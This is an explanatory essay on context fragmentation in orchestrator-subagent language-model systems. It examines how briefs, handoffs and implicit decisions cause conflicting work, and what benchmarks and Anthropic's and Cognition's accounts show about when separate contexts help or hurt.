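# Context fragmentation in orchestrator-subagent AI systems, and whether it prevents system-level planning

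## What orchestrators and subagents can see

An orchestrator-subagent system is a group of language models in which one model divides a task, gives the parts to others, and combines their results. Products for web research and programming use this arrangement. Each model works only from the text that the surrounding software gives it, and a subagent may get little more than a few paragraphs of instructions. Developers report that subagents in this position misread their tasks or produce conflicting work. These problems arise from context fragmentation, in which the information needed to fit the parts of a task together is spread across agents that cannot read one another's text. Whether fragmentation also prevents the system from planning as a whole is a separate, harder question, but it too depends on what each agent can read.

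### Agents and their contexts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools in a loop. The software sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool such as a web search or a command that opens a file. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents this loop in detail for OpenDev, an open-source programming agent. OpenDev's loop normally ends when the model replies without a tool call.

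The context is all the text that the model can read when it chooses its next action: the instructions, the request, its own earlier replies and the results of its tools. When engineers write that an agent "sees" something, they mean that it is in the agent's context. The context window is the maximum length of that text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By Bui's figures, one source file can take 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so about eighty files would fill a window of 200,000. To save space, OpenDev replaces older tool results with short references once the context is 80 per cent full, and at 99 per cent it has a model summarise the conversation, so even an agent working alone can lose text it read earlier in the same job.

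A trace is the full record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Software can keep this record even after the text has left the agent's context, and the people who read it are usually developers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that users of Research, a feature of its Claude assistant, complained that the agents missed obvious information, and that the engineers could not see why until they recorded full traces.

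An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. In products it is also called the lead agent, manager or planner. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of the task in its own context. The orchestrator uses a subagent much like any other tool. In OpenDev, the main agent makes a call to start a subagent, the software opens a new conversation with an empty history, the subagent runs its own loop there, and the call returns a summary. The brief is the instructions and background the subagent receives at the start. A handoff passes work or findings from one agent to another, usually as a summary.

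### One query through Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic's Research feature searches the web and the user's connected documents, then returns a report with citations. Anthropic described the feature's architecture in June 2025, using a query about AI agent companies as the example.

The software first creates a lead agent, whose context holds its standing instructions and the user's query. The lead agent begins by writing out its reasoning about which tools suit the question, how complex the question is, how many subagents to start and what each should do. Its instructions include rules of thumb for how many agents and tool calls to use. Simple fact-finding needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than 10 subagents.

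The lead agent then saves its plan to a store called Memory so that it can reread the plan later. Without a saved copy, the plan could be lost when the context passes 200,000 tokens and the software truncates it. Anthropic does not specify whether subagents can open Memory too, and if they cannot, the saved plan helps only the lead agent.

The lead agent then starts the subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each needs a brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Early versions of Research sent much vaguer briefs, which subagents misinterpreted. For the example query, one subagent might be assigned the companies that sell programming agents and another those that sell customer-service agents. A subagent's context starts with its own instructions and its brief, and grows with its own reasoning and search results. Because the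 contexts are separate, a subagent sees the lead agent's reasoning only where the brief includes it, and doesn't see the other subagents' searches. The published description also leaves open whether the software passes on the user's original wording.

In the 2025 design, the lead agent started a set of subagents and waited until all of them had finished, so it could not redirect them midway, and they could not coordinate with one another. If one subagent discovered that two of the companies had merged, a second subagent, halfway through a list that counted them separately, would have no way to find out.

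Each subagent finally condenses its findings and returns them to the lead agent. Anthropic considers this condensing the essence of search, since a subagent can go through many pages and return only the most important part. The lead agent does not see the pages the subagent discarded, or the reasons for discarding them, unless the subagent reports them. For long outputs such as code, Anthropic suggests that the subagent instead save the full work to external storage and return only a reference, so that any agent with access can read the original.

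Once the findings are in its context, the lead agent decides whether it has enough. If it doesn't, it can revise its strategy or start more subagents, and it can include first-round findings in the new briefs. In the sequence Anthropic describes, this is where one subagent's discovery can reach another. For instance, a second-round brief could mention the merger if the first subagent reported it and the lead agent saw that it mattered.

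Once the lead agent has enough findings, the system passes them all to a citation agent, which goes through the source documents and the research report to identify where citations belong. As described, the citation agent has no knowledge of the plan and doesn't need any. The user then receives the finished report.

No agent in this sequence has read everything the system has read. The lead agent comes closest, since it receives the query, writes the plan and gets every subagent's findings, but those findings are condensed.

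Research may well have changed since June 2025. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, a help page that was still online in June 2026, describes searches that build on one another but doesn't mention a lead agent, subagents or memory. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for developers, still refers readers to the 2025 post for the architecture. Anthropic has also added a research command to Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* says that a script decides which agents run next and holds their intermediate results. Because Claude Code is a separate product and its command has a different design, it doesn't show how Research works now.

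### How isolated a subagent is

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the current documentation for Claude Code, gives a more exact list of what a subagent can read. A new subagent's context contains its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's task message and, in most cases, the project's written rules and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not include the conversation with the user or the files that the orchestrator has already opened. The subagent can usually open those files itself, but its context may not indicate which ones matter. When it finishes, its result goes back to the orchestrator and its trace is saved in a separate file. OpenDev isolates its subagents in much the same way but does not save their messages, so anyone who later investigates a failure has less to examine.

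Claude Code also has a kind of subagent, called a fork, that inherits the entire conversation up to that point, including what the user said and what the orchestrator read. Anthropic recommends forks for work that would otherwise need too much background, and by default current versions let Claude start one without the user asking. Once the fork starts, the two contexts diverge, and only the fork's final result returns to the orchestrator. An orchestrator in Claude Code can also send a subagent corrections mid-task, which the 2025 Research design did not allow.

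Developers can therefore adjust how isolated a subagent is. Two subagents in the same session may differ greatly in what they can read, so a finding about briefed subagents may not apply to forks.

### Why developers split the work

A single agent could often do the whole job in one context, and Anthropic advises developers to try that first. One reason to use subagents is that some tasks involve more text than a single context window can hold. Five subagents with same-sized windows can read about five times as much as one agent, provided that they send back far less than they read. Anthropic acknowledges in the same guidance that this reason is weakening, because an agent can now summarise the older parts of its context and carry on.

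Splitting work between agents can help even when everything would fit in one context window. A model's answers can get worse as its context grows, and material from one subtask may be useless for the next. Anthropic calls this context pollution and illustrates it with a customer-support agent that needs some order details while diagnosing a technical fault. If the agent looks up the order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping information enter its context, but a separate agent can do the lookup and return only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

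Separating contexts can also keep relevant text out, because someone has to judge relevance before the two sets of information are combined. In the same example, Anthropic's sample code tells the lookup agent only to get the essential details for a given order number, and does not mention the fault. If the order history contained a clue, such as an earlier replacement of the same part, the lookup agent would have no reason to pass it on, and the support agent would not know to ask for it.

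Parallel search is the reason that applies most directly to Research, which did much better than a single agent on Anthropic's own tests but used many more tokens. In an example from Anthropic's later guide, two agents can investigate market trends in Asia and Europe at once because the two topics need no shared context. Anthropic's accounts of the benefits use different comparisons. In its 2025 post, Anthropic credits parallel searches with large time savings over an early version of the same system that searched in sequence. In the guide, it compares several agents with one, ranks thoroughness above speed as a benefit, and warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall.

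Developers also divide work to give each agent a narrower role. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, according to Anthropic. Bui adds that narrower roles are safer, because a subagent that explores code but has no tool for changing it cannot damage a file by mistake.

### Shared memory and the two questions

Shared memory is any store that several agents can read and write, such as a plan file, a code repository, a task list or a message board. It lets subagents read each other's discoveries directly. Without it, a discovery has to go up to the orchestrator and down again to reach another subagent, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear over several such handoffs. Some systems have shared memory even though nobody set it up for that purpose. For example, subagents in Claude Code start in the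 orchestrator's working directory, so they can read each other's file changes unless each has an isolated copy of the code.

Anthropic writes that in an orchestrator-subagent system, the orchestrator keeps a coherent view of the overall goal while the subagents stay with their own responsibilities. A system-level plan represents a goal of the whole system and assigns steps to several of its parts. An agent that has read only its own brief seems badly placed to form such a plan, though a brief can reveal a good deal about the larger task, and a subagent with file access can read more than its brief mentions. Do subagents that know only their part fail to plan for the whole, and does shared memory change the answer?

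## How missing context turns into conflicting work

Anthropic's example of separable work was two agents researching market trends, one covering Asia and the other Europe. But if the final report has to compare the two regions, both agents must use the same years and currency, and neither can tell from its own context which ones the other has picked. Their contexts are just as separate when no comparison is needed, but the comparison makes one agent's work depend on something that only the other has read or decided.

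### What counts as context fragmentation

Context fragmentation occurs when one agent lacks information that its part of the task depends on and another agent has that information. Agents that cannot read one another's context do not always meet this condition. If nobody asked the user which years to cover, the agents cannot learn what the user wanted by sharing context, although sharing would still let them settle on the same years. Fragmentation does not always cause a failure, because an agent that lacks a fact may guess it correctly.

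The information can go missing on the way down to a subagent, between subagents, or on the way back up.

When delegating, the orchestrator may have information that a subagent needs but leave it out of the brief. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a study of 1,062 annotated runs of three programming agents, describes such a case in one of them, Kimi Code. The task was to rebuild the Python package icecream, which had to export its own metadata. The brief for the subagent handling the package file did not mention the list of exports, and the subagent returned the file unchanged. The finished package still passed all its tests, so only someone who read the trace would have noticed the omission. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark that tests only brief-writing, also found briefs that looked clean but lacked the background needed to do the work. In one type of failure,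 the model put the instruction to read a file inside that same file.

Subagents can produce conflicting work when one makes a choice that another cannot see. Li and colleagues found an example in Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild python-fsutil, a package for handling files. One subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Both formats are reasonable, and no brief specified which to use. The first combined test run had nine failures from this and similar mismatches, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests.

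When a subagent reports back to the orchestrator, its summary can leave out an important finding. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured this kind of loss in chains of agents that passed on rules they had worked out. All six models tested lost something at the handoff. Those agents worked in sequence, without an orchestrator, but a subagent's summary has a similar weakness because the subagent has to recognise that a finding matters before it can report it.

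### Yan's argument against parallel subagents

Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that developers should by default rule out systems in which subagents work in parallel and another agent combines the results. He reasons that even the smartest person cannot do a job well without the context of what they have been asked to do, and that the same is true of models. When an orchestrator splits a job, every subagent gets only a fragment of that context. He adds that most real tasks have many layers of nuance, and that agents can miscommunicate any of them.

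Yan's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player keeps a small bird flying through gaps between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the areas that register collisions. It asks another for a bird that the player can move up and down. Neither brief, as Yan words them, names the game. The first subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The final agent then has to combine these two mistaken results.

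Copying the user's request into both briefs would fix this example by giving both subagents the name of the game, but Yan finds that too weak for real products. In a real product, the request is usually a conversation with many turns, and the orchestrator has probably made tool calls before dividing the work. Any detail from the conversation or the tool calls could change what a subtask means. If the user mentioned halfway through the conversation that the game must run on an old phone, a copy of the opening request would not include it. Yan's first principle is therefore: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages."

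Yan then repeats the example, with every subagent receiving the context of the agents before it. Both subagents now know that they are building Flappy Bird, but the bird and the background still come back in completely different visual styles. Each subagent had to pick a style to draw anything, and neither could see the other's choice. Each choice was an implicit decision, which an agent makes by acting, without stating it or being told to make it. Yan's second principle is "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

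### Why copying the task is not enough

The two versions of the example fail at different moments. When the orchestrator writes the briefs, it already has the name of the game in its context and can copy it into each one. The visual style hasn't been decided yet. The subagents decide it separately after the briefs are written, one by drawing the first pipe and the other by drawing the bird. Copying more text at the start, even the complete trace, can supply only what was decided before then.

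Forks in Claude Code start with the whole conversation, so they come close to satisfying Yan's first principle, but two forks that start together cannot see what the other does next. This divergence is useful when forks try several approaches in parallel from the same starting point, as Anthropic suggests, but it is a problem when they are building halves of one product.

The orchestrator can prevent some of these conflicts if it foresees a choice, makes it itself, and writes it into both briefs. Subagents can also work in turn, with the later one reading what the earlier one did. Yan's preferred design, a single agent that does everything in one continuous context, has the same benefit. Subagents could also talk to each other as they work, but Yan judged that agents in 2025 could not yet do this reliably enough to be worth it.

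Yan's two principles are easier to accept than his conclusion. He offers a hypothetical example and Cognition's experience with its own product, but no measurements. Full traces also take up room in the context window. For very long tasks, he proposes using a separate model to compress the history into key details and decisions. He admits this is hard to get right, and it can lose findings just as a subagent's summary can. A large handoff may not help even if it fits. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code put dozens of findings into an 80,000-character brief. The subagent that received it repeated much of the investigation and ran out of time before it wrote the required file.

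Conflicting decisions matter less when subagents only search, because it makes no difference if one writes tidier notes than another. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, points out that search subagents can still return contradictory facts. The main agent must then decide which to accept without having read what the subagents read. Yan has since narrowed his advice, and in *Multi-Agents* (2026) he accepts several agents as long as only one writes.

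### Anthropic's semiconductor searches

Early versions of Anthropic's Research feature sent subagents vague briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Anthropic reports that, given this brief, one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The brief did not specify which period to cover or how to divide the work. Anthropic does not say whether the user had asked about a particular year. If so, the lead agent left out something it had read. If not, each subagent made an implicit decision about the year, and the lead agent received findings about two different shortages. The duplicated searches are easier to classify, because neither of the two subagents could see that the other was already looking at 2025.

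Sharing the full trace would have helped the subagents identify the right year if the user had mentioned one. It would not by itself have stopped the duplication, because three subagents with the same instructions and background would still have had nothing directing them to different topics. Someone has to assign those topics, for example by giving one subagent 2021, another current supply in Asia, and the third current supply in the United States. Anthropic addressed the problem by teaching the lead agent to write the fuller briefs described earlier.

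Anthropic does not say how many times this happened, so the case shows that the mechanism occurs in a working system, but not how common it is.

### How often unstated choices match

Small chances of disagreement add up when a task leaves many choices open. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that two subagents face ten choices that no brief settles, such as units, file names and the form of a date. Suppose also that they match on each choice with probability 0.9, and that each match is independent of the others. The probability that all ten match is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

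0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the two parts fit completely only about 35 per cent of the time, even though the agents agree on nine choices out of ten on average. If the brief settles seven of the choices, three remain open and the probability of a complete fit rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If the brief settles none, the agents would have to match on each choice about 99 per cent of the time to reach 90 per cent.

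The assumption of independence is doubtful. Subagents often run on the same model and so share its defaults, so if one usually writes dates with the year first, the other does too. Shared defaults make matches more likely, so 0.9 may be too low for some choices, though it may be too high for others. Choices also affect one another. If two agents both decide that a game should look like an old arcade machine, they will probably agree on colours, fonts and sounds, but if they disagree about the overall look, they may disagree about all of these.

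When choices hang together, 35 per cent is no longer the right answer, even if the average match rate stays at 0.9. Suppose that the two agents share an overall interpretation 80 per cent of the time and then match on each choice with probability 0.98. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases they match on each choice with probability 0.58. The average is still 0.9, but the probability that all ten match is now

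0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Settling seven of the ten choices in the brief raises this to about 79 per cent, a much smaller gain than before. Stating the overall interpretation without settling any of the ten raises it to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. On these numbers, one sentence about the intended look helps slightly more than seven separate specifications.

Anthropic observes that agents with identical starting points can take completely different paths to the same goal. Subagents rarely have identical starting points, since their briefs differ, and their contexts drift further apart with every tool result. Yan argued in 2026 that two agents running the same model are less alike than one person doing both jobs would be, because each agent acts on its own context. He was writing about code review and did not measure how often two such agents make the same choice.

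In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two programming agents separate requirements for the same code. Neither agent knew that the other existed. In some tasks, the two halves had to share an interface, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that calls it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 produced halves that worked together on 57 per cent of these tasks, whereas a single agent with both requirements succeeded on 86 per cent. If 86 per cent is roughly the share of tasks that the model could do at all, the two copies produced compatible halves on about two thirds of those.

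That fraction does not measure how often individual choices match, because one task may contain several choices, the existing code settles some of them, and the researchers selected tasks that needed coordination. Still, shared defaults did not remove the problem. Across the settings in which agents worked in parallel, 53 per cent of the failures on these tasks occurred because the two halves differed on a name, a function's inputs or outputs, or the shape of the data, even though the software had merged them without reporting a conflict.

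Shared defaults can also do harm. In the semiconductor case, two subagents made the same choice when they should have made different ones. If the vague brief had led all three to choose 2025, their results would have been more consistent but less useful.

### Three problems that look similar

An agent may ignore a requirement that is in its context. A model's answers get worse as its context grows, which engineers call context rot, so a single agent that has worked for hours may break a rule it read at the start. If the rule was still in the agent's context when it acted, fragmentation did not cause the error. For an individual error, a trace can show whether the rule was there.

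Overall scores are harder to interpret because splitting a task both shortens each context and separates the contexts from one another. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tried changing only the length by clearing a single agent's context during long programming jobs. On one task, this closed most of the gap between the single agent and a better-performing group of agents. Most of the group's advantage on that task may therefore have come from fresh contexts, which a single agent can also have.

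The benefit of a short context can also hide the damage from missing information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model, separates the two by comparing an agent that starts from a summary with one that starts from all the earlier work. It measures each agent's loss as the negative logarithm of its probability of success. In simplified notation, let G_M be the loss with the summary and G_H the loss with the full work, and let A_M and A_H be the parts of those losses that come from context length alone. The cost of the missing information is then

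h = (G_M − G_H) + (A_H − A_M)

The term A_H − A_M adds back the advantage the summary gets from being short. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent succeeds 72 per cent of the time with either the long context or the summary, so the summary seems to do no harm. If the length of the long context cuts the probability of success by a tenth, and the length of the summary does not reduce it, then an agent with all the information and no penalty for length would have succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The information missing from the summary must therefore also have cut the probability of success by a tenth.

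Agents may also do poor work because they lack skill, and the usual way to control for this is to give one agent the whole job. *CooperBench* (2026) did this with programming tasks that each involved two features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested each agent's half separately. They counted a competence failure when an agent's code failed its own tests, and an integration failure when both halves passed alone but no way of merging them passed together. In some runs, agents could check their code against the tests as they wrote it. In those runs, on tasks where both requirements meant changing the same piece of code, one agent with both requirements succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for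 two agents that each had one requirement and its tests. The same model could do almost all of these tasks when a single context held both requirements, so lack of programming skill cannot explain most of the difference.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems in which an orchestrator delegates programming work. It classifies each failure caused by a missing field name according to which agents had the name. If the orchestrator had it but never included it in a call to a subagent, the failure counts as a hand-off loss, which is fragmentation. If no agent had the name, the orchestrator failed to ask the person who wanted the software for it. If the subagent received the name and still got it wrong, the subagent made a mistake in its own work. Hand-off losses also depend partly on skill, since writing a good brief is a skill and a more capable orchestrator may leave out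 less.

Agents can also damage each other's work by writing to the same place. Li and colleagues put this in a separate category from missing context. In one of their examples, two subagents in Claude Code each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for its test files, and one unknowingly continued with the other's files. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* likewise lists edits to the same file separately from work that needs subagents to coordinate.

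The two problems overlap, because an agent that knew which folder the other was using could have picked a different one. They differ in whether giving each agent its own copy of the files would help. Separate copies would have prevented the mix-up over the temporary folder, but they would not have helped with python-fsutil, where the subagents were already writing separate files and still disagreed about whether a permission was a number or text.

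## When separate contexts help and when they hurt

The day after Yan advised developers not to build multi-agent systems, Anthropic described one that had beaten a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own research tests. The two companies were building different products. Anthropic's subagents only looked up information, while Cognition's agents wrote code. In code, one subagent's choice can break another's work, as happened with the disagreement over file permissions in python-fsutil.

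### Reading and writing

LangChain (2025), a company that makes software for building agents, compared the two posts the following week and concluded that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. Reading here means searching the web or opening a file, and writing means changing the thing the user wants, such as a program or a report. Subagents that read different pages don't change them, but if two subagents write incompatible halves of a program, the orchestrator has to take the code apart. Implicit decisions affect reading too, as the semiconductor searches showed, but LangChain expects conflicts between writers to do far more damage.

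This distinction leads to the single-writer design, in which several agents may read, search or review, but only one changes the product. Research fits this design because its subagents gather material and one agent writes the report. OpenDev applies the same rule to its task list. Bui reports that OpenDev's subagents can search code in parallel but have no tools for editing the list, because simultaneous updates could leave it inconsistent.

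According to Yan, most multi-agent systems in use as of April 2026 still restricted their subagents to reading. Devin, for example, can ask a subagent for background on a codebase. Yan considers such subagents closer to tool calls than to collaborators. A single-writer system also gives up the ability to have several agents build at once.

### What the 90.2 per cent measures

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The team did better, and stronger models don't explain the result because Sonnet 4 is the smaller of the two. One question asked for all the board members of the companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

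This question is very easy to split because each company's directors can be looked up separately. A subagent needs little more than a list of companies and the instruction to find their boards. Anthropic says its system does best on questions like this, which involve several independent lines of search, and is less suited to most coding tasks because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel.

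Anthropic hasn't published the scores behind the 90.2 per cent figure or the number of questions used. If the figure is a relative improvement, as the wording suggests, it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 per cent or from 40 to 76. The engineers began testing with about twenty questions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the result comes from that set.

The team probably also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic's later guide for developers gives a range of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks. If the lone Opus 4 had been allowed to use as many tokens as the team, it might have found more of the board members.

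Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find information. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 per cent.

Tokens did not necessarily produce 80 per cent of the team's advantage. The BrowseComp analysis used a different test from the 90.2 per cent result, and the share of variance that tokens explain depends on which runs are included. That share will be large if token budgets vary widely and the models are similar. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave one agent a larger budget. Anthropic reports a larger performance gain from moving to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet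 3.7.

### Separate contexts or more tokens

To measure what separate contexts contribute, researchers have to give the single agent as much compute as the group, because the choice of comparison can reverse the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, shows this with data from Choi and colleagues on debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single attempt. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from the extra attempts and the discussion removed some of it.

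Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below baselines that either used several samples or had a matched budget. But most of those systems were debates, in which every agent starts from the same question, unlike subagents that search different sources.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested a design closer to an orchestrator with subagents on questions that required connecting several facts. A planner split each question into parts, several workers answered them in parallel, and another agent combined their answers. Tran and Kiela compared this design with four other multi-agent designs and a single agent, all with the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers.

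With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent across four models and two sets of questions, and the planner-and-workers design averaged 36.9 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6 and 39.9 per cent. Some other designs nearly matched the single agent at the larger budget, including debate, which reached 42.0 per cent. But the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

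Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem about what happens to information when it passes through an intermediate step. Let C be all the text that a single agent can read, let M be a message that another agent writes from C, and let P_e be the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve with a given text. Then

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

An agent that has C could write M for itself and continue from there, so it never has to do worse than an agent that has only M. This argument holds in practice only if M contains nothing from outside C and the agent uses C perfectly.

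Models do not make perfect use of long or messy text, so Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the text and compared the single agent with a chain of agents that worked in sequence. The chain did better when they masked 70 per cent of the tokens or replaced 70 per cent with random ones. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the gap narrowed but the single agent stayed ahead. This last test is the closest to the context pollution that Anthropic gives as a reason for using subagents, so the result is some evidence against that reason. But they ran the test on one fairly small model, and a few irrelevant sentences are a mild disturbance compared with hours of tool results.

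The requirement that M contain nothing from outside C matters more for products like Research. A subagent that searches the web writes its summary from pages that the lead agent has never opened. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so none of them could find anything new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the general condition. Let Y be the correct answer, X_shared the text that every agent has, and X_1 to X_K the texts that only one agent each has. Messages between the agents can add information about the answer only if

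I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

The private texts must together contain information about the answer that the shared text does not. Agents that have all read the same text may still benefit from extra reasoning, but they have no new evidence to give one another.

Context fragmentation requires much the same condition, so a bad handoff can do damage in the tasks where separate contexts have most to offer. In his own experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence and let the agents debate. They scored worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

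For the board-member question, the effect of using more tokens is hard to distinguish from the effect of separate contexts. Researching dozens of companies takes many tokens, and subagents let the system use them without filling any one context window. A single agent that clears its context as it works might do the same, as one did on a long programming job in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. Anthropic has not published a run in which Opus 4 managed its context this way with the same token budget as the team, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed to the 90.2 per cent gain.

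### Why the same team gains on one task and loses on another

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since extended), gave agents tools and tried to hold the budget constant. It tested nine models on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. One kind of team had an orchestrator and subagents. In another, the agents discussed the task as equals. A team and a single agent could take the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer. This matches the budgets only roughly, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, because steps can differ in length.

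The orchestrated teams had the following results, with the change given relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
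| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs done by typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The average effect of adding agents was −0.3 per cent across all the teams and benchmarks, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average.

Kim and colleagues looked at traces from the two extremes. In the financial tasks, subagents could separately analyse regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and did not analyse it in enough depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team had one subagent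 research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, which was the only job that needed doing separately.

The financial tasks and PlanCraft score almost the same on the researchers' complexity scale, 0.41 and 0.42 out of 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. They differ in whether each step depends on the one before.

PlanCraft is weaker evidence for harm from missing information than it first appears. Every agent could see the state of the game, so the others could have read the inventory themselves instead of having a subagent check it. The budget was fixed, so the subagent's messages also took up steps that the team could have used for the task. With a larger budget, the team might have lost less. The 50 per cent drop measures the total loss from coordination, and fragmentation accounts for only part of it.

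The other rows show that the distinction between reading and writing explains only some of the results. The largest gain came on a task that consists mostly of reading, and the largest loss on a task where each action changes the situation for the next. But browsing is also reading, and there the orchestrator made practically no difference. On the same benchmark, agents that talked to one another directly gained 9.2 per cent, and agents that worked separately and had their answers joined together lost 35 per cent. Web searches seem to need some exchange between the searchers, at least when a question cannot be split as neatly as a list of companies. The near-zero result also fits the view that tokens were a large part of Anthropic's success, since Anthropic's team of agents could use more tokens than the single agent and this one could not. The models and questions were different, though,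 so the comparison is only suggestive.

The loss on SWE-bench Verified is surprisingly small for a writing task, given how badly the paired agents did in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that their tasks required two pieces of code to fit together, whereas fixing a reported fault may need only one change. The SWE-bench figure is also imprecise. Each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems, so its result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

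Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb: once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. The exact number deserves little confidence, because it is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. The first, the effect of the number of agents by itself, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench is also an exception, since the orchestrated team did 19 per cent worse there even though the single agent was well below the threshold. How much the steps of a task depend on each other is a better guide to whether more agents will help.

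An orchestrator can also recover context that a single agent would have dropped. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they needed from earlier in the task. The rate was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents, 24.1 per cent for agents that worked separately with nobody comparing their results, and 8.3 per cent for orchestrated teams. The researchers credit the orchestrator, which brings the findings together.

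Adding still more agents creates other problems. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, each agent's share becomes too small for good reasoning beyond three or four agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), where teams built web applications, token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. Token use doesn't show, however, whether eight agents built better applications than three.

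### Splitting by context

Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious than its 2025 post. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. Anthropic still recommends several agents to limit context pollution, run work in parallel or specialise roles, but in other cases it expects the overhead of coordination to exceed the benefit.

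Developers often divide a job by type of work, with one agent to plan, one to write the code, one to test it and one to review it. Anthropic's guide advises against this in most cases, because planning, writing and testing the same feature draw on the same knowledge, and some of it is lost at each handoff. In one experiment, agents in these four roles used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests. The python-fsutil run gave these tasks to separate agents, and the function and its tests did not match.

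This advice permits some parallel writing that a strict single-writer rule would forbid. One agent can build the part of a website that users see while another builds the part that runs on the server, if somebody has already settled the interface between them, meaning the requests that one part sends and the data that the other returns. Components that need constant adjustment to each other should stay with one agent, even if they are in separate files.

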